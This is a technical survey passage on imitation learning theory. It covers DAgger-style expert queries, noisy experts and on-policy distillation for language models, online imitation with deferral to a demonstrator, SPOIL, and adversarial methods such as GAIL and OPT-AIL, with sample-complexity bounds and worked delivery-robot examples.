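Starting with queries alone can waste labels. Suppose a robot's route runs along a cliff edge, with a safe slope on the other side that leads down to a rest area that is hard to leave. An untrained robot keeps falling off the cliff, so it collects labels for only a few states per episode. A cloned robot stays on the edge but gets trapped in the rest area, which the expert never enters. Li and Zhang's hybrid method first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings, then queries the expert. They prove that on such a problem, a modest set of recordings and a constant number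 of queries are enough to match the expert, while either source alone needs far more data. In a simulation with 1,200 ordinary states, the hybrid improved immediately when it started from 3,200 recorded actions, but with only 200 it first had to learn the cliff edge by falling off.

Other methods try to choose more carefully which states to label. According to *Physical AI*, ThriftyDAgger queries the expert when an ensemble of policies disagrees or the task seems likely to fail, and HG-DAgger lets a human take over whenever the policy performs poorly. The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) requests labels after the episode ends, and only for states unlike those already in the data. These rules can save effort, but STAGGER's guarantee doesn't directly apply to them because its proof uses labels from randomly chosen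 states.

The proofs also assume that the expert's answers are right. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that repeatedly switching control between the policy and a person can make the system oscillate, which makes it hard for the person to give good corrections.

### When the expert's labels are noisy

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. At each decision, the noisy expert follows a clean expert with probability 1−η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner only has access to the noisy expert but has to match the clean one. The result doesn't contradict that of Foster, Block and Misra, because their learner only has to match the expert it observes.

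In a recorded demonstration, the expert's errors also determine which states come next. With η = 0.2 and H = 100, only about one demonstration in five billion contains no errors. If errors are hard to undo, almost no demonstration shows what the clean expert does late in an episode. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations must grow exponentially with H in the worst case, even if the clean expert is deterministic and the learner knows the noise exactly. Their matching bound for cloning contains the factor (1−η)^(−H−2), which is about 190 for η = 0.05 and 7.7 billion for η = 0.2.

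With queries, the robot carries out its own action, so a wrong label doesn't send it anywhere. If the clean expert is deterministic, the learner doesn't even need to know the noise. It only needs the clean action to remain the most likely label. Let α be an upper limit on η, and let ρ be the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The clean action then has probability at least 1−α and any other at most αρ, so the condition is α(1+ρ) < 1. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is, on average, at most of order

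log|Π| / [(1 − α(1+ρ))²·n].

For a million policies, α = 0.2 and noise spread evenly over four actions, reaching a distance of 0.05 takes about 490 episodes at any horizon, ignoring constants. The bound for cloning gives about two trillion demonstrations at H = 100. Clean experts that randomise are much harder to recover. The practical form of their guarantee requires known noise, and the number of episodes grows with H²/ε², reaching about 86 million for the same target at H = 100.

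The motivation for this work is on-policy distillation, which trains one language model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text is behavioural cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, much as DAgger's expert labels the learner's states. The theory suggests that during training the student should always write its most likely token, as it will when in use, instead of sampling. Sriraman and colleagues call this variant NAIL.

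The experiments covered two tasks. In the first, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest. With 20% noise, NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions. But the noise was harsher than in the theorem, because after the first error in a text the teacher produced only noise. This particularly hurts students that generate their own text, since the teacher's feedback is useless after their first error.

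The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher of one billion weights and a student of 270 million. The noisy teacher was the same model at a sampling temperature of 4, which flattens its probabilities so much that its accuracy fell from 60% to zero. Only one version of NAIL learned anything from it. Raising the temperature doesn't change which token the teacher assigns the highest probability, so the correct signal was still present, but human errors may not preserve it. With the clean teacher, all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning. Noise is unlikely to explain that result, and the student's smaller size is a more plausible reason.

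On-policy distillation also has weaknesses that this model of noise doesn't explain. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student with several teachers. Fine-tuning on the teachers' text leads the student towards the average of their probabilities, while the usual form of on-policy distillation leads it towards their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. If there are two possible answers, and one teacher gives the correct answer 99% while the other gives it 50%, the average is 75% and the rescaled geometric mean is 91%, so on-policy distillation preserves more of the confident teacher's knowledge. If the teachers instead give it 90% and 0.01%, the average is 45% but the rescaled geometric mean is only 3%, so one badly mistaken teacher can nearly erase a correct answer. Di and colleagues suggest that the student's starting policy can act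 like a second teacher, so the effect may appear with a single teacher too.

### Learning without restarts

DAgger learns to recover by making mistakes, and it starts afresh with each new episode. No reset is possible after a robot wrecks itself or loses a customer for good. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a guarantee for a single, endless run without resets. The environment and the expert (called the demonstrator in the paper) may both depend on everything that has happened so far.

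The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it decides whether to act as follows:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight. A model counts as a serious candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it.
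2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with this lowest probability. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability θ it lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose one serious candidate goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the other goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The learner then goes left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.3, and defers with probability 0.1. If one candidate always goes left and the other always goes right, the learner always defers.

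Under this rule, as long as the true model is among the serious candidates, the learner is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it. If we include the cases where the learner defers, an action is at most 1+θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, so an event that the demonstrator would never cause remains impossible.

The theorems limit how often the two conditions behind this argument fail. Let w be the prior weight of the true model. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is a serious candidate at every step. The expected sum of θ³ over the whole run is at most

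|A|·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. Since this sum is finite, deferring becomes ever rarer, although it may never stop entirely. A further theorem combines these facts into a bound on the probability of any bad event, given its probability under the demonstrator. Repeated episodes aren't necessary because the bounds count prediction errors along one history, and the learner asks before it acts on an uncertain prediction.

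Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, the learner deferred about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The theorem guarantees far less than this performance. With equal prior weights and 17 actions, its limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the learner could defer at every step for an agency's entire existence without reaching it. The bound on bad events contains the same constant and falls only with the cube of a logarithm, so in this example it is useful only for events that the demonstrator would practically never cause. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with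 a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, which often considerably raises the true model's weight.

Computation is also an obstacle. A learner whose list of models included every linear-time program, weighted by its length, would be computable in theory, but it would have to track an enormous number of programs. A demonstrator whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits would start with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The travel example is manageable because each model consists of 12 separate numbers, which the learner can update one at a time.

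The engineer must also choose α well below w without knowing w, and keep the demonstrator available indefinitely. Most importantly, the true demonstrator has to be on the list. If it isn't, all the serious candidates may agree on the same wrong action, and the learner will take it without asking.

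## Learning a value function from recorded demonstrations

Behavioural cloning and DAgger try to reproduce the expert's actions, even when the choice is arbitrary, such as which of two equally long corridors to take. But to match the expert's return, a learner may only need to estimate how good each action is, which might require a smaller function class and fewer demonstrations.

### One decision with several right answers

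Suppose the delivery robot has reached an office and must leave the parcel on the desk, on the shelf, at reception or in a locker. It earns a point if the place is acceptable for that parcel. For each recorded parcel, the learner sees only the acceptable place that the expert happened to choose.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* gives the learner a list F of candidate rules, each stating which places are acceptable for which parcels. The true rule must be on the list, but the expert may choose among acceptable places in any way. A small class of rules can therefore allow a very large class of experts. For example, if a rule accepts two places for each of 1,000 kinds of parcel, 2^1,000 deterministic experts follow it, along with infinitely many that randomise.

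The reverse problem doesn't arise if the expert is optimal. An engineer can turn a class of a million policies that includes the expert's into at most a million rules, each allowing only the actions that one of the policies might take. A learner that follows the rule for the expert's policy takes only actions the expert might take, so it is optimal too.

In the extreme case, every place is acceptable for every parcel. The learner can then match the expert's return without any demonstrations, but it could not learn where the expert would leave a new kind of parcel, however many demonstrations it saw.

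### Why maximum likelihood fails here

To maximise likelihood, the learner first needs a class of policies, and there are two natural ways to build one from the rules.

One option is to include every policy that obeys some rule on the list. Suppose one rule accepts only deliveries to reception, the other accepts reception or the doorstep, and the first is true. Every demonstration then shows a delivery to reception. A policy that uses reception for the recorded parcels and the doorstep for all others obeys the second rule and gives every recorded action probability 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. If almost every parcel looks new, as it would to a camera, this policy fails almost every time, however many demonstrations there are. The theorem shows only that some policy with maximum likelihood fails. Training might settle on a better one, but maximising likelihood does not favour it.

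The other way is to include one policy per rule, which chooses uniformly at random among the places that rule accepts. This class has only as many policies as there are rules, but it doesn't contain the policy of an expert who favours one place. Suppose there are 200 pigeonholes and the expert always uses number 1. The true rule accepts numbers 1 to 101, and a false rule accepts number 1 and numbers 102 to 200. The true rule's policy gives each recorded action probability 1/101, while the false rule's policy gives it 1/100. Maximum likelihood therefore always selects the false rule, whose policy picks an acceptable pigeonhole only 1% of the time.

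### A vote with changing weights

The method in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* lets the rules vote. Every rule starts with weight 1, and the learner goes through the recorded parcels one at a time:

1. It picks the place with the most support, adding up the weights of the rules that accept each place.
2. It looks at the expert's choice and sets the weight of every rule that rejects this choice to zero.
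3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's choice but rejects its own.

The first round has four rules, of which D is true. The parcel is a letter, and the expert puts it on the shelf.

| Rule | Places accepted for a letter | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Desk, shelf | 1 | 1 |
| B | Desk | 1 | 0 |
| C | Desk, reception | 1 | 0 |
| D | Shelf, reception | 1 | 2 |

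The desk has the most support, so the learner picks it, which is a mistake. The learner never finds out that the desk was wrong, because it sees only that the shelf was acceptable. But rule D now outweighs rule A, the only other rule left, so the learner makes no more mistakes. Without the doubling, A and D would have one vote each, and the learner could make another mistake on the next parcel.

The number of mistakes is small for any list of rules. The learner's choice had at least as much support as the expert's. The rules that accept only the learner's choice therefore weigh at least as much as those that accept only the expert's. The first group drops to zero and the second doubles, so the total weight never rises above its starting value, |F|. The true rule always accepts the expert's choice, so its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, and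 therefore

M ≤ log₂|F|.

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence of parcels. For a simple majority vote among the surviving rules, the bound is |F| − 1, and some lists of a million rules cause at least 499,999 mistakes.

The learner saves the policy it had before each of the n demonstrations and, for each new parcel, uses one of these policies chosen at random. Its average error rate is at most log₂|F|/n, so if F contains a million rules, about 400 demonstrations are enough to bring it down to 5% or less. With the published constants, a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence requires about 5,300 demonstrations. Neither number depends on how many places there are or how many of them are acceptable.

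If the expert sometimes chooses unacceptable places, the learner has to change the weights more gently, because one bad demonstration would otherwise eliminate the true rule. Let Δ be the expert's own shortfall from the best possible score. Ignoring constants, the learner then falls short of the expert by at most

√(Δ·log|F|/n) + log|F|/n.

The main obstacle is computation. The learner stores a weight for every rule, which is impossible if the rules are all the possible settings of a neural network. The method also covers language models if a whole response counts as one action, but Viano and colleagues point out that finding the response with the most support then means searching through all possible texts.

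### From one decision to many

Viano and colleagues prove that reward realisability is not enough for longer tasks by constructing two-decision tasks in which the learner knows the reward function exactly. Each of many starting rooms has two doors, one of which leads to a room with a reward. Action values would identify the right door, but the learner knows only which rooms contain rewards, so it has to learn the right door separately for each starting room.

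*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* introduces SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), which learns action values from recordings alone. It starts from the performance difference lemma in the version with the expert's states and the learner's values:

J(expert) − J(π) = E Σₕ [Q^π(xₕ, aₕ) − Q^π(xₕ, π)].

Here π is the learner's policy and Q^π its action value. The states xₕ and actions aₕ come from the expert's episodes, and Q^π(x, π) is the average of Q^π over the actions that π might take in state x. The recordings supply the states and actions, and the learner knows its own policy, so the only unknown is Q^π. SPOIL replaces it with the worst case in a class G of candidate value functions. For any candidate Q, let

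L(π, Q) = E Σₕ [Q(xₕ, aₕ) − Q(xₕ, π)].

If G contains Q^π, the gap is at most the largest value of L(π, Q) over all Q in G. If this maximum is small, π performs nearly as well as the expert.

SPOIL looks for such a policy by alternating between two updates:

- **Critic.** Among all candidates in G, the critic picks the Q with the highest L(π, Q) on the recordings. This is the candidate that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's.
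- **Actor.** In every state, the learner multiplies the probability of each action a by e^(ηQ(x, a)) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The step size η is a small positive number.

Suppose the critic's candidate assigns 38 points to the lift and 31 to the stairs. With η = 0.1, the update roughly doubles the odds of taking the lift rather than the stairs, since e^0.7 is about 2. If a candidate assigns two corridors the same value, the update leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. After K rounds, SPOIL outputs one of its K policies at random.

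### The guarantee and its rates

Let πₖ be the policy in round k and Qₖ the critic's choice. The class contains the true action value of πₖ, and the critic chose the candidate with the highest L on the recordings, so Qₖ has at least as high an L there as the true action value. Moving from true averages to recorded ones and back adds the estimation error twice. The average gap is therefore at most

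average of L(πₖ, Qₖ) + 2·(estimation error).

The first term is the actor's regret, as in the analysis of DAgger, with the critic determining the loss functions. Under the actor's update, this term shrinks like 1/√K for any loss functions the critic produces. More demonstrations reduce the second term.

The theorems cover tasks that never end, where a reward t decisions ahead is weighted by γᵗ. The effective horizon H is 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to 100 decisions. The table shows how many recorded state-action pairs SPOIL needs for a gap of ε, as a fraction of the largest possible return. The last column is for H = 100, ε = 0.05 and four actions, with either 50 features or a million candidate functions. All entries ignore constants and some logarithmic factors.

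| Value class | Pairs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of d features | d·H²/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| General class with a cover of size N | log\|A\|·log N·H⁴/ε⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

In the linear case, the critic's weight vector points in the direction of the difference between the average features of the expert's actions and those of the learner's actions in the same states. The sum of all past weight vectors is a single list of d numbers, which determines the learner's policy. In a general class, the policy after K rounds depends on K different functions, so the set of policies the learner could have reached grows with K, and so does the estimation error. More rounds therefore require more data, which explains the worse rate.

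These numbers are far higher than those for cloning with a small policy class. For a class of a million policies, the log-loss bound for a randomising expert requires about 13,000 demonstrations. That bound exceeds 2 × 10⁸ demonstrations only when log|Π| is above about 250,000, which corresponds to a network with roughly 11,000 32-bit weights. Including SPOIL's constants and logarithms would raise this threshold more than a thousandfold.

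SPOIL's bound also looks weak for a single decision, where a value class is the same as a reward class. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* estimates that SPOIL would need on the order of log|A|·log|F|/ε⁴ demonstrations, compared with log|F|/ε for the weighted vote with an optimal expert.

In return, SPOIL's guarantee requires no assumption about the expert's policy. The expert may act randomly, change its behaviour over time or base its actions on past events, as long as the state contains everything that affects rewards and later states.

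### What the value class must contain

The proof uses the fact that G contains the action value of every policy πₖ that SPOIL produces. These policies aren't known in advance, so *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* assumes that G contains the action value of every possible policy. This assumption, called all-policy value realisability, is much stronger than assuming that G contains the expert's action value, and it restricts the environment.

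For the robot with 50 features, the action value of every policy must be a weighted sum of those features. This includes a policy that turns round whenever it sees a red door, although the value of going forward then depends on where all the red doors are. One kind of environment that meets the condition is a linear Markov decision process. Its rewards and transition probabilities are themselves weighted sums of the features φᵢ:

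r(x, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(x, a)·wᵢ and P(x′|x, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(x, a)·mᵢ(x′).

Substituting these into the Bellman equation, with later rewards discounted by γ, gives

Q^π(x, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(x, a)·[wᵢ + γ·Σ_x′ mᵢ(x′)·V^π(x′)].

The policy affects only the numbers in square brackets, so the action value is a weighted sum of the same features for every policy. But we have no reason to expect a real building to behave this way for a given set of 50 features.

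A larger class doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Viano and colleagues note that the class only has to contain the values of the policies SPOIL might generate. But every function an engineer adds lets SPOIL generate new policies, whose action values must then be in the class too. By contrast, the expert's action value is one fixed function, so the class can always be enlarged to include it.

### IQ-Learn and the benchmarks

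Before SPOIL, the best-known way to learn action values from recordings was IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021). *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* shows that the two methods have the same objective, L(π, Q), if we remove IQ-Learn's regularisation (extra terms that keep the policy random and the rewards small). IQ-Learn computes the best-response policy for each candidate Q and searches for the best Q. Without regularisation, this search is unstable, because when a candidate Q gives two corridors almost equal values, a tiny change in Q can switch the best response from one to the other. SPOIL instead changes the policy gradually and updates the critic, Q, in response. Its objective directly bounds the gap in return, and Viano and colleagues see no clear way to get such a bound for IQ-Learn. They also cite a result by Xu and colleagues (2026) that objectives like IQ-Learn's can reduce to behavioural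 cloning and still suffer from compounding errors.

The first experiment with SPOIL used a randomly generated linear environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. There were two experts, one with a simple policy based on the features and the other a three-layer neural network trained to copy the first. SPOIL did well with both. Cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. The environment was much simpler than the policy class, which favours SPOIL, and according to the paper the opposite is not unusual.

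The second experiment used three standard control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The learner saw only every 20th step of each demonstration, or every 5th in LunarLander, to make the tasks harder. SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning. These results are evidence for the objective but not for the theorem, because the critic took a single gradient step per round instead of finding the best candidate, a standard reinforcement learning method approximated the actor's update, and nobody checked whether the networks could represent the action value of every policy.

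Viano and colleagues tested what happens when the networks are too small. Their expert had two layers of 64 neurons, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64. With 10 demonstrations and 64 neurons per layer, cloning did well on all four tasks. As the networks shrank, SPOIL generally got worse faster than an interactive method that only has to represent the expert's value. This fits the theory, although small networks can also be harder to train.

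### When the class contains only the expert's value

When the performance difference lemma uses the expert's action value, it adds up losses over the learner's states, which recordings don't cover. This makes it hard to require only that G contain the expert's action value, though that would be far more convenient. Viano and colleagues prove that the difficulty is real, using a task with three states and two decisions.

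In delivery terms, the robot starts at a junction. Going left takes it straight to the mail room, where it earns a point. Going right takes it into a room with two doors, A and B. One door leads to the mail room and the point, and the other leads nowhere. In building 1 the right door is A, and in building 2 it is B. The expert knows which, but always goes left. Its action values are:

| | Left at the junction | Right at the junction | Door A | Door B |
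|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Building 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Going right is worth a full point to the expert, because it would then pick the correct door. Let G contain just these two value functions, so that it contains the expert's action value in either building. Both functions value left and right equally. A learner that derives its action probabilities from the values in G therefore has to go left and right equally often, even though every demonstration goes left. Half the time it ends up in the room with two doors. The recordings are identical in both buildings, so they don't reveal the right door, and in at least one building the learner picks the wrong door at least half the time. Its average loss there is at least

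1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a point,

however many demonstrations it has.

The result covers any policy whose action probabilities depend only on a weighted combination of the candidate values. This includes SPOIL, IQ-Learn and a policy that picks the highest-valued action and breaks ties evenly. It doesn't include behavioural cloning, which solves the task after one demonstration by copying the left turn.

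All-policy value realisability would also make SPOIL succeed here. The class would then have to contain the action value of a learner that picks doors at random, for which going right is worth only half a point. Because this function assigns a higher value to the expert's left turn, the critic would select it, and the actor would shift towards going left.

### A lower bound for every offline method

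A learner could combine the two approaches by copying the expert wherever it has a recording and using values elsewhere. To show that this does not work in general, Viano and colleagues build a larger task from many copies of the junction. Each episode starts at one common junction or one of X rare ones, which have probability 8ε/X each. The direct route at each rare junction may be left or right, and the expert always takes it. The correct door is the same throughout the building. The value class still has only two members, one for each door, because both directions are worth a full point to the expert at every junction.

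At a rare junction it has never seen, the learner has no information about the direct route or the correct door. In the least favourable building, it loses 1/4 of a point there on average. The chance that n demonstrations have missed a given rare junction is (1 − 8ε/X)ⁿ, so the average loss is at least

8ε × 1/4 × (1 − 8ε/X)ⁿ = 2ε·(1 − 8ε/X)ⁿ.

If n is at most X/(32ε), the last factor is at least 3/4 and the loss is at least 1.5ε. Any offline method therefore needs more than X/(32ε) demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most ε. With X = 10,000 rare junctions and ε = 0.05, it needs more than 6,250 demonstrations, even though the learner only has to choose between two value functions.

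The rare junctions allow 2^X combinations of direct routes, so log|Π| is about 0.69X. The guarantee for cloning therefore also requires a number of demonstrations proportional to X/ε. On this task, knowing a small value class reduces the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs by at most a constant factor.

### Coverage by the expert

The difficulty disappears if the expert visits enough states on its own. For example, if the expert in the first task turned right in one episode out of ten, it would lose nothing, and the recordings would soon show the correct door.

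Viano and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for SPOIL in which the class only has to contain the expert's action value. Let g(x) be the loss from following the learner's policy for one decision in state x and the expert's afterwards. The gap in return is the sum of g over the states the learner visits. Suppose that no policy SPOIL might output reaches any state, at any decision, more than C times as often as the expert does. If g is never negative, then

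J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ C·(sum of g over the expert's states).

The sum on the right is L(π, Q) with the expert's action-value function as Q. The class contains this function, so SPOIL keeps the sum small. The expert has to be optimal, because otherwise the learner's action might be better than the expert's in some states, and negative values of g there could offset large losses elsewhere.

In the example, C is 10 because the expert enters the room with two doors in a tenth of its episodes, while the learner might enter it in every episode. The number of demonstrations the guarantee requires grows with C² if the value class is convex, such as weighted sums of features, and with C⁴ in general. C = 10 therefore multiplies the number by 100 in the convex case and by 10,000 in general.

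Viano and colleagues don't consider coverage easy to achieve in practice. If the learner might clip a door frame and the expert never does, C is infinite. An optimal expert doesn't make mistakes, so it reaches unusual states only through varied starting points, chance events or choices between equally good actions. The probabilities of successive choices multiply, so a state that the expert reaches only after five such choices, each made 10% of the time, can raise C to 100,000.

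An engineer can improve coverage by starting demonstrations in unusual places or by disturbing the robot while the expert drives. The inequality still holds for states collected this way, provided the expert's recorded action is optimal in each. But the engineer has to guess which states the learner will reach. In the task with many junctions, asking the expert is much more efficient, because one answer in any room with two doors reveals the correct door for the whole building. Viano and colleagues give an interactive algorithm that solves the task this way.

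## Practising in the environment without further expert labels

A learner that can practise in the environment or a simulator can run its own episodes and compare them with the expert's recorded ones, without querying the expert again. If the delivery robot clips a door frame and gets stuck, nobody tells it which way to turn, but its episodes now differ from the expert's, and it can practise until the difference disappears. Adversarial imitation methods such as GUITAR make this comparison with a critic, which searches for rewards that separate the learner from the expert.

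### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng developed an early version in 2004 under the name apprenticeship learning. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For the delivery robot, let the first feature be 1 at every decision where it is on schedule, and the second be 1 at every decision where it keeps a safe distance from people. If F₁ and F₂ are a policy's average totals per episode, its return is

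J = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂.

The gap in reward between expert and learner is therefore the same weighted sum of the differences in their totals. If the vector of weights has length at most 1, the gap is at most the length of the vector of differences. A learner that matches both totals earns as much as the expert under every reward of this form, without copying the expert's actions or learning the weights.

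| | On schedule | Safe distance | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90 | 80 | |
| Policy 1 | 84 | 72 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 88 | 88 | 8.2 |
| Even mix of both | 86 | 80 | 4 |

Suppose the robot starts with policy 1, which is 6 and 8 points behind the expert. The critic picks the weights that make the expert's lead largest, 0.6 and 0.8, which give a lead of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10 points. The robot practises with these weights as its reward, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and learns policy 2. Policy 2 beats the expert under these weights, but it is more careful than the expert and still slower. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the two policies, its totals average 86 and 80, and the largest possible gap falls to 4. In the next round, the critic would put all the weight on the schedule.

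Syed and Schapire (2007) treated the problem as a game in which the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The critic does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner is furthest behind. Extra care no longer counts against the robot, so policy 2's largest gap is only 2 points. A policy that scores higher than the expert on every feature would beat the expert whatever the weights. But the engineer has to know that more of each feature is better. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) presents both versions as special cases of one problem.

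The learner only knows the expert's totals from the demonstrations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, all d estimated totals are within

H·√(log(2d/δ)/(2n))

of the true ones with probability at least 1−δ. For 1,000 demonstrations, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 4.7 points with two features and 6.2 points with 50. The number of states and the complexity of the expert's policy don't matter.

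### Choosing how much the critic can see

The same argument works for any class F of reward functions. Define the largest gap as

max over r in F of [J(expert) − J(learner), both measured with reward r].

If F contains the true reward, the learner's real shortfall can't exceed this number. Swamy and colleagues (2021) call the approach moment matching and show that it covers many imitation methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses a neural network as the critic. The network is trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for pairs that the network classifies as the expert's.

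F can be too small or too large. If the critic can score only the schedule, a robot that rushes past people can reach a gap of zero. If the critic can represent any function of a camera image, it can give one point to every recorded image and none to any other. Camera images almost never repeat, so each recorded episode then earns 100 points and every new episode earns none, even one driven by the expert. The gap is the same whatever the robot does, so practice can't reduce it.

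An engineer can check the critic by keeping some demonstrations out of training and scoring them after it is trained. If these held-out demonstrations score far below the training demonstrations, the critic has memorised its data. If they score about the same as the learner's episodes, but a person can easily see that the robot behaves worse than the expert, the critic is too weak. If they score well above the learner's episodes, the critic is detecting a real difference, and the robot needs more practice or a better policy class.

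Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave an early guarantee for this trade-off with function approximation. They study endless tasks and measure the average reward per decision. Suppose there are n recordings of T decisions each, and the expert's situation becomes nearly independent of its past after about ζ decisions. The recordings then count as roughly m = nT/ζ independent examples. If training finds the best available policy for the recorded data, its largest gap exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most order

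√(log|F|/m),

where |F| is the size of a cover if the class is infinite. With 100 recordings of 10,000 decisions each and ζ = 100, m is 10,000. For rewards that are weighted sums of 50 features, suitably scaled, the bound is then about 0.15 points per decision, ignoring constants.

This bound depends only on the reward class, so a complicated policy class doesn't increase the number of demonstrations needed. But the bound assumes the learner's own average rewards are known exactly, so it doesn't count the practice needed to estimate them. It also assumes that training succeeds. For one family of rewards, Chen and colleagues prove that alternating updates of critic and policy converge, but possibly to a point far from the best policy.

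### OPT-AIL

Later work counted practice episodes too, at first for restricted classes. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021), for instance, covers linear function approximation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, then introduced OPT-AIL, which works with general classes F of rewards and G of action values. In each round:

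1. The learner runs its latest policy for one episode and saves the result.
2. The critic updates its reward so that the demonstrations earn more than the learner's past episodes. It uses an online learning algorithm whose regret vanishes over time, as in the analysis of DAgger.
3. The learner fits an action-value function Q from G to the new reward, using all its past episodes.
4. The next policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state.

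After K rounds, OPT-AIL outputs one of its policies at random.

The third step minimises

(Bellman error of Q) − λ·(highest value of Q at the start).

The Bellman error measures how badly Q violates the Bellman equation on the practice episodes. The second term makes the fit optimistic. Suppose every episode so far used the main corridor, which is worth 60 points under the current reward. One candidate Q values the untried side corridor at 20 points and another at 90. Both fit the data equally well, so the second term selects the candidate with the higher value, and the robot tries the side corridor. If the side corridor is worth 90 points, the policy has improved. If not, the new episode gives this candidate a large Bellman error, and it is not selected in later rounds.

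To bound the gap of the policy πₖ in round k, the proof splits it into two parts:

J(expert) − J(πₖ) = [gap under the true reward − gap under the critic's reward] + gap under the critic's reward.

The first part is small on average because the true reward is in F. If the gap under the true reward were consistently larger than under the critic's choices, the critic would have a large regret. For the second part, optimism means that the predicted value at the start is at least roughly what the expert would earn under the critic's reward, so the gap is at most roughly the difference between what Q predicts for πₖ and what πₖ actually earns. The generalised eluder coefficient, c, limits the total of these differences when each Q fits all earlier episodes. It is small in environments where earlier episodes help a lot in predicting what new policies will do.

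With at most one point per decision, and ignoring constants and some logarithms, OPT-AIL comes within ε of the expert if

n ≥ H²·log|F|/ε² and K ≥ H⁴·c·log(|F|·|G|)/ε².

Here |F| and |G| count the functions available for a single decision. Errors in the optimisation steps add to the gap.

Reward realisability is not enough for tasks with several decisions, so the theorem also restricts G. For every reward in F, G must contain the best achievable action value. G must also be Bellman complete, meaning that applying one step of the Bellman equation to any function in G, with any reward in F, gives a function in G. As with SPOIL, enlarging G may not help. However, no class has to contain the expert's policy.

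Xu and colleagues point out that OPT-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, by a factor of order H, if the expert randomises and the cloned policy has separate parameters for each decision. With shared weights, the cloning bound for a randomising expert grows as H²/ε², as OPT-AIL's does. For a deterministic expert, a million policies and a gap of 5 points out of 100, cloning needs about 670 demonstrations, while OPT-AIL's formula gives about 5,500 for a million rewards. OPT-AIL's theoretical advantage therefore depends on whether rewards are much simpler than policies, or on whether the learner can represent the expert.

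The practical version replaces the exact steps with gradient updates of neural networks. Xu and colleagues tested it on eight simulated control tasks, with trained networks as experts and 500,000 steps of practice. The method clearly beat cloning, and it matched or beat earlier adversarial methods on every task. With a single demonstration, it was the only method to come close to the expert on three of the tasks, including one in which a two-legged robot must run.

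### Learning the dynamics

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) introduces MB-AIL, which updates the critic in much the same way as OPT-AIL. Unlike OPT-AIL, it also learns a model of the transition probabilities. It keeps every candidate model that fits the practice episodes almost as well as the best one. Among these, it picks the model and policy that together give the highest predicted return under the critic's reward. The classes of rewards, models and policies must contain the true reward, the true dynamics and the optimal policy, respectively.

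The guarantee is called second-order because it depends on how much returns vary. Scale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1. Let σ_E² be the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in F, and σ² the largest variance for any policy the method might choose. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, MB-AIL needs

n ≥ σ_E²·log|F|/ε² + log|F|/ε

demonstrations and

K ≥ [1 + σ²·(c′·log|P| + log|F|)]/ε² + (c′·log|P| + log|F|)/ε

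practice episodes, where P is the class of models and c′ plays a similar role to c. The horizon appears only in the logarithms.

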